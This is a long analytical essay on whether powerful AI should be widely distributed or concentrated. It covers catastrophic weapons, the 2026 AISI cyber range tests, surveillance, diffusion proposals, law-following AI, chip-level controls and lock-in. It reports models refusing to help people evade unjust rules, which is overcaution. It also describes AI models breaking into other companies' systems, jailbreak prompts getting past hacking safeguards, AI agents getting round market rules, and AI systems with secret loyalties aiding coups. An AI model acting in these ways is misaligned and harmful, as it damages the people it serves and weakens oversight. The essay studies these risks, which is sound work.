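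Nobody knows whether the weapon in the opening premise is possible. The post's candidates include mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms, and because of this risk a group of 38 scientists urged in 2024 that nobody create them. cousin_it, who defends cheap weapons as a check on rulers, sees no historical trend towards easier mass destruction, because only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons and such countries could always kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did. That is a good point about weapons that need rare materials and big factories, but it is less reassuring about biology and software, which need neither.

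Whether somebody would use the weapon depends on skill as well as motive. In a made-up example, if one person in a million wanted to kill on a vast scale, one in ten thousand had the skill, and the two were unrelated, about one person in the world would have both. If AI gave everyone the skill, about 8,000 people would. Lack of skill has probably saved many lives. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people.

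Honest owners might also cause harm without meaning to, if their AI breaks into other people's systems. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and several versions of Anthropic's Claude breached outside systems too, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The claim about retaliation is persuasive when many groups are armed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so 36 pairs could misread each other's intentions. With a thousand armed groups, there would be 499,500 pairs. A country also has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, and diseases are harder to trace than missiles.

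Restricting the AI itself may not be the only solution. Governments can restrict materials, as they do with uranium. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found this effective for open models that work with proteins, but noted that the protection may not survive further training.

Central control doesn't prevent all misuse either. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra with prompts designed to get round its safeguards against hacking. The model refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for its predecessor, but about one attempt in twelve still worked. A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least watch for people who keep trying, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

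Restriction doesn't obviously require a single ruler either. Treaties, inspections and export controls have helped keep the number of nuclear states at nine, though it also helped that bomb materials are hard to make. The post itself imagines two governments cooperating. A small group of governments might watch each other while keeping the technology from everyone else, but their citizens would still have to rely on elections and courts to restrain their own governments.

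The last premise, that most people could live well under a monopoly, depends on how its rulers would behave. "Whether power corrupts, and whom it attracts" gives reasons to doubt that the public could count on their goodwill.

The argument is strongest as a conditional. If one cheap weapon could devastate the world and no defence worked, letting billions of people make it would be a terrible mistake, and quite a lot of repression would be better. But the post treats the condition as nearly certain. A monopoly set up to prevent such a weapon might be very hard to remove if the weapon turned out to be impossible.

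### A gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon

Seth Herd, who made the case for a secure ruler, thinks people who compare AI to guns miss what is most dangerous about AI. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he points out that a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas advanced AI could design new weapons and better AI. He therefore compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. People who start with equal AI might have very unequal weapons within a month.

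His argument concerns AI that can quickly improve itself or invent weapons capable of threatening humanity. It assumes that such inventions are possible, that one owner can develop them without others noticing, and that whoever uses them first will probably win. He doesn't apply it to current open-weight models, or even the next generation, which he thinks may make the world safer.

Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), described the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. With only one round, nobody can punish a betrayal later. Herd worries that decent people would hesitate to order their AI to hide, build an army and attack, and that the most vicious people would win because they would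 not hesitate.

How much pressure a peaceful person would feel to strike first depends on how often attacks succeed. Suppose lasting peace and victory are worth the same to this person, and defeat is worth nothing. Let $w$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let each of $N$ other owners attack with probability $q$. Ignoring complications such as several attackers getting in each other's way, waiting is better than attacking if

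$$(1 - qw)^N > w$$

If $q$ is 1% and half of all attacks succeed, the person should wait if there are up to 138 other owners, and strike first if there are more. If only one attack in twenty succeeds, the limit rises to almost 6,000. With eight billion owners of whom only one in a billion would attack, waiting is still better as long as attacks succeed less than about a fifth of the time. Herd's dilemma is therefore real when attacking works well, but large numbers alone don't create it. (The calculation covers only the motive to strike first. A failed attack might still kill millions of bystanders.)

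A reader of Herd's 2024 post argued that if the first attack reliably wins, the first group with such AI could also reliably stop everyone else from building it. If stopping everyone is too hard, attackers should not expect to win so easily. Herd replied that stopping everyone might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off until somebody worse acted. He concluded that the first groups would probably try to stop everyone else anyway, before the technology spread.

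The argument assumes that a corrupt person could develop a weapon in secret, and this is the assumption that most needs testing. The inventor of a new weapon usually has to build it and try it, and big factories are hard to hide. But Herd expects factories and computers to shrink as technology improves, and to spread to places that are hard to inspect, such as underground or in space.

### Whether defence can keep up

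Buterin would rather make attacks fail than decide who may hold the technology. His programme, d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, aims to speed up defensive, decentralised technologies so that dispersed power is safe. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, was about 8 or 9%. But he was also afraid of the obvious solution, which is to give one organisation all the power. That, he said, would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". (His policies for spreading technology belong to the next section.)

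Encryption is a technology that favours defence. Each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the owner. Unless somebody finds a shortcut, a person with a cheap phone can therefore keep a message secret from a government with a thousand data centres. Vaccines can also favour defence, but eradicating smallpox with them by 1980 took a worldwide campaign directed by the World Health Organization, so defensive technology is not always decentralised.

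cousin_it goes further and argues that world takeover is a receding target. As attackers get better AI, so does everyone else. Somebody's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. A future terrorist might have weapons that could have conquered the world of 2026, but the terrorist would have to use them against the better-defended world of the future.

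This is a good reason to doubt that a small group could take over the world, but premise 4 is about irreparable harm, which may be much easier to cause. An attacker who only wants to kill can choose the least protected people. Vaccines and cures also take time to develop. COVID-19 had killed about 1.5 million people by official counts when regulators approved the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus.

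cousin_it also needs people to be dangerous, because he thinks rulers respect only those who can harm them. The harm each person can do would have to be large enough to worry a government but too small to devastate a country. If each person could kill a hundred others and one in a million did so each year, 800,000 people would die annually, more than the world now loses to murder. Civilisation could survive that, but most people would probably demand a much stronger state.

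Herd objects that defensive acceleration would work only if every field of conflict favoured defence, because attackers can choose the field. If there were twenty independent fields, each with a 95% chance of favouring defence, the chance that all twenty did would be 36%. At 99% each, it would be 82%. The post on offence-dominant weapons adds that the cost of defence grows exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers can concentrate on whatever is least protected.

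The requirement is a little weaker than Herd suggests, because defence can take more resources than attack in some fields as long as no attack does irreparable harm. A country can rebuild after a bombing it couldn't prevent. Some defences also cover many threats at once. Good air filters, for example, work against both natural and artificial germs, so the resources defence requires need not grow exponentially with the number of threats. Still, a single field in which one person could kill a billion people would make premise 4 false.

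### What the cyber tests of 2026 found

The best recent evidence comes from computer security. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest practice network it had built. The network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security than an earlier network that a model first defeated in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

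Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, and that AISI's chief executive said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

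Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI agents responded to the intrusion. It was also small and lacked one standard Windows protection and the latest security updates, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). However, the models might have done even better with a larger budget or human guidance.

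Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also thought the network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on an earlier outside test by the security company Irregular, found that the model was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws but about the same at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

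AI's hacking skills are improving fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is almost sixfold growth a year, whereas its estimate from the previous November implied less than threefold. Attackers are using these skills. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

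These figures leave out the cost of defence, so they don't establish that computer security is offence-dominant. Defenders can buy the same skills. AISI reports that when it used several models to search its own research platform for flaws, one found a serious flaw for less than £150. Two British government trials used leading models to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems. An owner who finds a flaw first can remove it for every user.

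Defenders can stop a multi-step attack by blocking any one step, so the common claim that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to fix them all is only partly true. Exploiting the flaw in AISI's platform, for example, took five separate steps. If defenders had an even chance of blocking each step, the attack would succeed only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$).

Defenders have to move more slowly than attackers. A criminal doesn't care if an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital has to check what its own agents might break. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attacks to grow and thinks automated defence might struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Many organisations have also neglected basic precautions for years. The NCSC's chief executive blamed that neglect, rather than AI itself, for the gaps that AI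 is now exposing, as ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports. This is mildly encouraging, because neglect is easier to fix than an inherent weakness.

Much of the present protection comes from companies keeping their best models on their own computers, with safeguards on. The NCSC's deputy technology chief expects open-weight models to match the skills shown in the Zero Energy test during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which would give defenders about a year to prepare. Anyone who downloads one of these models will be able to remove its safeguards. When people run a model themselves, a company can't switch it off for honest owners, but it can't refuse criminals' requests either.

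Even so, most cyberattacks do harm that people can repair, for example by restoring a company's files from a backup, whereas deaths from a plague are permanent. Favorable evidence about computer security would therefore not be enough to defend premise 4.

### Watching everyone

If defence fails in some field, somebody has to stop attackers before they act. Herd thinks this would eventually require close monitoring of every computer and workshop that could produce a terrible weapon. The people who ran the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to prevent. They could use the monitoring to find bomb-makers, but also journalists' sources, strike organisers and judges with embarrassing secrets.

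Surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning a catastrophe, and a system detects 99.9% of them. It misses eight, any of whom might still succeed. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces eight million false alarms, or about a thousand for every real attacker. The authority would have to investigate all these people or choose among them, and a corrupt official could easily hide a few political enemies in such a long list.

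Giving everyone else weaker AI as a counterweight might not help much. Herd argues that if the authority's AI is strong enough to stop any dangerous project, it can probably also overcome any resistance. He allows that citizens with weaker AI might still make oppression harder, as some people say guns do, but he doubts this would hold against superintelligence. A tyrant with such AI could use propaganda to keep one person's sacrifice from inspiring others.

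Monitoring materials would be less dangerous than monitoring people. A company that screens DNA orders doesn't need to read its customers' letters. This approach works best when a weapon depends on something scarce that few suppliers make, and it gets harder as the ingredients become common. In the easy-nukes world, governments would have to monitor materials as ordinary as window glass.

Herd also suggests dividing control of the surveillance system among many parties, using encryption so that none of them could read the data alone. An AI that anyone could inspect would answer only narrow security questions, such as whether a laboratory was making a banned organism, and would keep everything else private. A corrupt official would then need many accomplices to misuse the system, as on the eleven-member council. Herd doesn't know whether this is technically possible. Even if it is, somebody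 has to decide which questions the AI may answer, and a government facing an election would be tempted to add questions that served its own interests.

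## Proposals for keeping powerful technology evenly spread

Premise 5 requires the spread of a technology to last. Several proposals aim to stop anyone from getting as far ahead with AI as the Ngāpuhi of New Zealand once did with muskets. Most appoint someone to enforce the rules, and that person may be corruptible too.

### Improving everyone's AI in small steps

One plan starts by giving everybody a personal AI assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligence. Developers then build a slightly better one, keeping the improvement small enough that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined. They give the new version to everyone and repeat the process. A developer who kept the new version to themselves would risk a conflict with the rest of the world and should expect to lose.

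The plan tries to remove the reward for betrayal rather than relying on developers to be good people, so it guards against corruption that comes from tempting situations.

The contest function, which turns each side's resources into its chance of winning, gives an idea of how small the steps must be. Suppose a developer has 20% of the world's AI resources, and its new model makes those resources twice as effective. Its strength is then 0.4, and everyone else's combined strength is 0.8. The developer wins one time in three if decisiveness ($m$) is 1, and one time in five if $m$ is 2. If only half of the others oppose it, both sides have a strength of 0.4 and the odds are even.

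A cautious company would probably not accept those odds, but somebody who badly wanted to rule might. Developers would also face the same temptation at every step. If one of them took the one-in-five gamble at each of ten steps, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed is 89% ($1 - 0.8^{10}$).

Smaller steps help only up to a point. Even with no improvement, a developer with a fifth of the resources would win only 20% of the time at $m = 1$ and 6% of the time at $m = 2$. Gradual release therefore works best when computing power is also spread out. Today, computing power is far from evenly spread.

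The others also have to notice the betrayal. A developer that secretly used each new model to build the next could be three doublings ahead before anyone reacted. It would then have a strength of 1.6 against 0.8, and would win 80% of the time at $m = 2$.

The plan's proponent gives it a 1 to 10% chance of working and would much rather see an international pause. The plan isn't obviously easier than a pause, because it needs many of the same measures. Countries would have to sign a binding treaty that limited AI development and banned recursive self-improvement, monitor chips, and be able to shut down a developer who broke the rules. They might do this with a remote switch on every data centre, but whoever controlled the switches could turn off everyone else's AI.

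The proponent also doubts that gradual release would help against weapons that are easier to use than to stop. One reader suggested trying to predict what destructive capabilities each step would add, and delaying release until people had countermeasures. This seems sensible, but each delay also extends the time when only the developer has the new model.

### Making companies share

Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc programme aims to make dispersed power safe, has also proposed that governments spread technology. They could require interoperability, so that products from different makers work together, make companies share what they know, or tax technology that companies keep to themselves.

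Requiring interoperability is the mildest of these proposals. Since the end of 2024, new phones sold in the European Union have had to use the same type of charging port. A similar rule for AI might let people move an assistant's memory of them to a rival company, which would make it harder for the first company to exploit them.

The tax would work somewhat like the EU's carbon charge on imports, with a higher rate for more proprietary products and no tax on open technology. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year in a country that taxes fully closed products at 20%. Publishing its methods would save it $2 billion a year, so it should publish them if secrecy is worth less than that, but it will pay the tax if secrecy is worth $20 billion. The tax would therefore lead companies to publish moderately valuable secrets but keep the most valuable ones.

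Mandated diffusion is best suited to leads that grow through ordinary business, without anyone planning to rule. It would do little to stop someone already planning a coup, since they would happily pay a tax or fine.

A 1956 American antitrust settlement shows what compulsory sharing can achieve. The Bell System, which dominated the telephone business, agreed to license all its existing patents without charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telephone equipment. Bell could still shut competitors out of the telephone equipment market, so they gained little from its patents. AI companies might similarly publish their methods while keeping the chips, data and customers that make the methods useful.

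Governments would have to enforce these rules and would be tempted to apply them mainly to foreigners. A government gains a lot by forcing a foreign company to open its technology, and much less by opening up its own arms manufacturers. No outside body could easily make the United States or China share military AI.

Diffusion does have the advantage of being hard to undo. Once thousands of people have copied a design, a later government can ban it but can't make them forget it. That supports premise 5, but it is a serious problem if the design turns out to be for a weapon.

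### Giving rival institutions the same AI

Forethought recommends sharing different capabilities with different people, because a few are too dangerous for the public:

| Capability | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public, wherever possible |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, and auditors |
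| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

When a strategic capability is too disruptive to publish, Forethought proposes still giving auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties, foreign governments and others the same access to it as the head of state and the company's executives. That access would have to include enough computing power to run a similar number of copies.

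Keeping powerful technology evenly spread guards against officials and executives who would misuse an advantage that others lacked. It also makes them less likely to try. For example, a legislature with advice as good as the president's could work out the purpose of a clever legal manoeuvre by the president.

Sharing AI among government institutions works only while they remain rivals. Once Hugo Chávez's allies controlled Venezuela's assembly and supreme court, giving all three branches excellent AI would have strengthened him further, and his opponents would have needed their own access.

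Forethought proposes combining the sharing of technology with rules for armies. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, armies should buy their AI systems from several suppliers, and each system should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. More speculatively, a country could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens, so that only human soldiers, who can refuse orders, could put down a human revolt.

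The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of building in a secret loyalty to somebody. If a coup needs two of the three systems, the chance that a plotter could have enough systems falls from 10% with one supplier to about 3%, even if all the disloyal systems serve the same person. If one system is enough because the others would stand by, the chance rises to 27%. If all three suppliers design their robots with the same company's AI, the chance could return to 10%. Forethought therefore wants the AI used in design to come from several companies too.

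Forethought proposes that AI companies have separate teams handle different stages of development and several people review the code. Staff would also record a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and store it in several places, so anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked them for help with a coup.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It hopes that the protections would still prevent an opportunity from arising, and that leaders will accept them now because no leader knows who will be strongest later. That reason becomes less persuasive as one company or country pulls ahead. Many of the protections also slow work, which would give a leader who wanted to remove them a respectable excuse.

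### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Shared access gives more people the means to resist a ruler. Another approach would make the ruler's own AI systems refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey their users only within the law. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a human expert would. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

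The idea has a precedent in ordinary law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents remain responsible for crimes they commit for somebody else, so that employers can't profit by passing illegal work to their staff.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prisoner to show how replacing a human official with an AI can leave a victim without a legal remedy. The prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. A warden punishes him for rudeness by forging a doctor's note to withhold the medicine, and he goes blind. He could sue a human warden, but an AI warden isn't a person he can sue, the medical staff believed the note was real, and the state may be immune.

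They would therefore have governments test AI agents before using them in sensitive jobs, and reject any that don't reliably follow the law. Courts could cancel official orders that came from AI henchmen. Government agents could also refuse to deal with other agents without a certificate of lawfulness.

Punishing whoever misuses the AI may not work well against officials. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that immunity and pardons often protect officials, and that governments often pay their damages. The workshop's participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI less than its human staff.

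Law-following AI would guard against a ruler who wanted machines to carry out crimes that people might refuse to commit. It could be more dependable than people in one way, because an officer deciding whether to fire on a crowd may wonder what the other officers will do, while a well-designed robot would refuse whether or not the regime seemed likely to fall. But if all the robots misinterpreted the law in the same way, they would all make the same mistake.

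Deciding what the law requires is the difficult part. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but developers would have to stop it from factoring in a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. Many rules that bind a president never come before a court. American presidents also have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, which might conflict with a requirement that the branch's AI sometimes reject their interpretation.

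Letting judges settle every question would also be dangerous, because people would have strong reason to bribe or threaten a judge whose ruling alone could change the behaviour of every government AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest leaving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Forethought worries that even a committee could stage a coup if superhuman AI deferred to it completely. If a supreme court declared itself the government today, it would fail because soldiers would ignore it, but machines trained to obey the court would follow its orders.

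Some abuses are also legal. The Venezuelan assembly enlarged the supreme court by passing a law, and a law-abiding AI would presumably have helped to carry it out. Other harmful actions may be legal because lawmakers had only people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of many AI agents learning to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets.

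Requiring everybody's AI to follow the law could help an oppressive government. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law and made strikes a crime. A law-abiding assistant might have refused to help a shipyard worker organise one. It would be better to hold a government's AI to a strict standard and give citizens' assistants more freedom, at least for peaceful dissent. O'Keefe and colleagues lean this way, since they are most confident about strict rules for government AI and unsure what to require of private users.

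Developers would have to build these limits into their models, and they can make exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this constitution does not apply to the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation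 unconstitutional in August.

Both sides had a reasonable fear. A company that can make an army's AI refuse orders has some unelected power over the army. But if it can't, the government decides the limits on its own machines.

### Rules built into the chips

Laws and contracts depend on people keeping their word. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building some of the rules into the hardware by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out.

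The second processor could sign a statement about how the owner had used the chip. For example, it could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. If somebody tried to open the case, a separate mechanism would erase the secret key used to make those signatures, and might also burn out the chip. The processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training runs that skipped a safety test. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep their chips working.

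Such chips could make sharing a model safer. A developer could load a model onto another country's chips so that the country could run it privately but not copy or alter it, and the developer could not take it back. If foreign customers had held Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026, the American order could not have cut them off. They would have had only partial control, because they could have kept the model running but not inspected or changed it.

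Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss using the chips to keep countries evenly matched. Countries could cap the computing power that goes into a model, or agree to share the leading models. They could also give each bloc a veto by letting it disable much of the others' AI computing power. A country that was falling behind could then bargain for the leaders to slow down or share. These measures would mainly guard against governments that might race ahead out of fear or ambition.

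Rival countries would first have to trust the chips. One solution is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if they disagree. An international body would also oversee the factories and take some chips apart. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but less than a 10% chance if only 100 were sabotaged. Sampling is therefore useful against secret training of a powerful model, which would require many sabotaged chips. It is much less useful against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a finished model.

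Aarne and Petrie also estimate when two rivals would keep to such an agreement. Suppose a country values the existing balance of power at 1, victory in an AI race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning whenever the race doesn't end in catastrophe, and $c$ is the chance of catastrophe, it should stay in if

$$(1-c) \times 0.75 \times 1.5 < 1$$

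This holds when $c$ is above about 11%. If catastrophe is worse than defeat, a somewhat smaller risk is enough, which fits Aarne and Petrie's figure of 10%.

The result depends on how much the leader values victory. A leader who valued it at 3 would stay only if the risk of catastrophe were above 56%. People who badly want to dominate others are therefore the hardest to bind, and they may also be the quickest to persuade themselves that the race is safe.

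A secret flaw in the chips could make enforcement worse than having no agreement. If one country discovered how to break the rules on its own chips, it could race ahead while everyone else's chips still enforced them. It might also refuse to sign the update that would lift the rules from the other countries' chips. Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify behaviour would probably be more stable, because a country that caught another cheating could respond immediately.

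An agreement between governments might also leave their citizens unprotected. Aarne and Petrie would keep the restrictions off personal devices, always allow some computing on small clusters, and require many countries to approve any new rule. These precautions protect citizens better from one hostile government than from several that agree. Most governments dislike leaks and tax evasion, for example, and might find it easy to agree on rules against tools that make both easier.

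Engineers would still have to solve several difficult problems to secure the hardware against governments. Even then, chips can't detect every abuse. A chip might be able to measure a model's size, but it can't distinguish using the model's advice to plan an election campaign from using it to plan a coup.

### How many people should hold the keys

Monitoring raises the same problem of control. Seth Herd suggests dividing a surveillance system among many parties. Part of this is already practical, because cryptographers can split a key among eleven holders so that any six together can unlock the data, but any five learn nothing from their parts.

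The designers would have to choose how many keyholders must agree. Suppose that each of the eleven has a 30% chance of being corrupt, as in the example of the town council, and that the corrupt ones work together:

| Keyholders who must agree | Corrupt ones can misuse the system | Corrupt ones can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.0002% |
| 6 | 8% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.06% | 69% |
| 11 | 0.0002% | 98% |

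Requiring more keyholders makes the system harder to abuse but easier to obstruct. With nine keyholders, the system would hardly ever be used to read private messages improperly, but corrupt keyholders could usually block a search for a plague laboratory.

Different decisions could require different numbers of keyholders. Six might be enough to ask whether a laboratory is making a banned organism, while adding a new kind of question might take nine. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for chips, in which changing the rules could need the consent of many countries, but a licence from any one of several countries would keep a chip running. A single hostile government then couldn't write a new rule or turn off somebody's computer.

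The figures assume that keyholders become corrupt independently. Eleven officials from one ministry would be a poor choice, because a single minister could pressure them all. Judges, engineers and officials from rival countries would be better, although they might take longer to agree in an emergency.

### Who restrains the enforcers

The proposals differ in how much power their enforcers need, and in what would remain if the enforcers gave up:

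| Proposal | Main enforcers | What they could do if corrupt | What remains if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Governments in a treaty | Turn off other people's AI | Older models on people's own computers |
| Mandated diffusion | Governments and tax offices | Exempt their friends | Technology already published |
| Shared access | AI companies and governments | Cut off their opponents | Very little, if companies run the models |
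| Law-following AI | Developers, testers and courts | Make exceptions or twist the law | Existing models, until someone retrains them |
| Hardware guarantees | A group of governments | Restrict or disable chips together | Chips with old rules, or dead chips if they need updates |
| Divided monitoring | Keyholders | Spy on people if enough collude | No warning of hidden attacks |

Of these proposals, mandated diffusion needs the enforcer that would be least dangerous if corrupted. A corrupt tax office could let a friend's lead grow, but it couldn't take back what others had already copied. Because the enforcer has so little power, mandated diffusion is also a weak defence against somebody determined to get ahead. A treaty organisation that could shut down any data centre would be a much stronger defence, but capturing it would also give someone much more power.

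One response is to make the enforcers restrain each other. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among the people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems. They treat AI systems as a fourth actor in society because these systems increasingly make important decisions. They also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, where several centres of power already exist. In a dictatorship, people would first have to create those centres.

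Even in a democracy, this approach is partly circular. Rivals can enforce a rule against a leader only while they are strong enough to stop the leader, so the approach can protect a balance of power only where one already exists. People would therefore have to set up these schemes before anyone gained a large lead, and the leaders at the time would have to accept them.

An imperfect scheme can still be worthwhile. If enforcement cut the yearly risk of collapse from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that power stays spread out for a century would rise from 37% to 82%. But if the enforcers had a 1% chance of seizing power each year, the total risk would be about 1.2% a year, and the chance of lasting a century would fall to 30%.

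## Whether a world of dispersed power stays open to change

Even the best proposals for keeping power spread out leave some risk every year that it will concentrate, and premise 5 sets no date after which that risk stops mattering. Lock-in could also happen while power stays spread out, if the world becomes fixed in some other way and nobody can correct its mistakes.

### How an institution could last a million years

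Governments have always changed eventually, because rulers die, supporters change their minds, neighbours invade and inventions disrupt the existing order. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes of change. The paper uses AGI to mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

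An institution first has to keep an exact record of its goals, which computers do well. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given place, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies on several continents would also let the record survive an earthquake. The institution could store whole artificial minds that understood its rules, and wake them to settle unforeseen cases.

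The institution then needs staff who stay loyal. AI systems that keep learning might slowly change their values, so it could reset them often to an earlier version. For an important decision, it could brief many fresh copies in different ways and let them vote. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep them from hearing it, or even put a stop to philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this step than of the others, though they know of no convincing objection to it.

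Finally, the institution must stop outsiders from overthrowing it. Here they assume it already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It would then have the resources to assign a loyal AI to watch each person, and could prevent anyone from building a rival army or escaping to another star. They think the institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions if it met no powerful aliens.

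Only this last step needs concentrated power. A small country could use the same methods to freeze its own laws for as long as nobody invaded it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no institution in history has had the kind of dominance that lock-in would require. They think markets and democracy can govern even the far future, and that regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from becoming so dominant. This is a good objection to treating lock-in as a purely technical question. The historical record is weaker evidence, because nobody could have run a world government before fast transport and communication.

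### Lock-in without a world ruler

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes several ways in which events this century could shape the very long run. Most of them do not need a world ruler:

| What could fix the future | How it would work | Does it need concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | AI police and soldiers obey it forever | Only to cover the whole world |
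| AI-enforced treaty | Several countries build their armies to obey it | No |
| Very long lives | The same people keep their power and opinions | No |
| Designed successors | People choose the values of their children and AI systems | No |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | No |
| An end to invention | No new technology upsets the existing order | No |
| World government | No outside rival puts pressure on it | Yes |
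| Very strong defence | Nobody can take what others hold | No |

Moral progress could stop even in a free country if people designed their successors. The physicist Max Planck thought science advanced mainly because older scientists died and a new generation took over. If morality advances in the same way, parents could stop it by making sure that their children agreed with them.

Very strong defence, which Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme tries to achieve, poses a problem for people who want to spread power. If nobody can conquer anybody, the first division of resources may last indefinitely. MacAskill expects this to matter most in space, where huge distances could make a settled star system very hard to attack. If stars went to whoever arrived first, the groups that happened to be strong when the first ships left could keep most of them.

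### One party wins

A world of many powers could become fixed in three main ways. The simplest is that one of the powers wins. This could happen quickly, through a compounding lead, or slowly. Suppose ten powers share the world and one absorbs another every thousand years on average. If no absorbed power ever breaks free, only one will be left after about nine thousand years. In the past, empires also broke up into new states, but permanently loyal AI officials could prevent that.

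A country might outgrow all the others without fighting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first took the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain about a billion times as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth.

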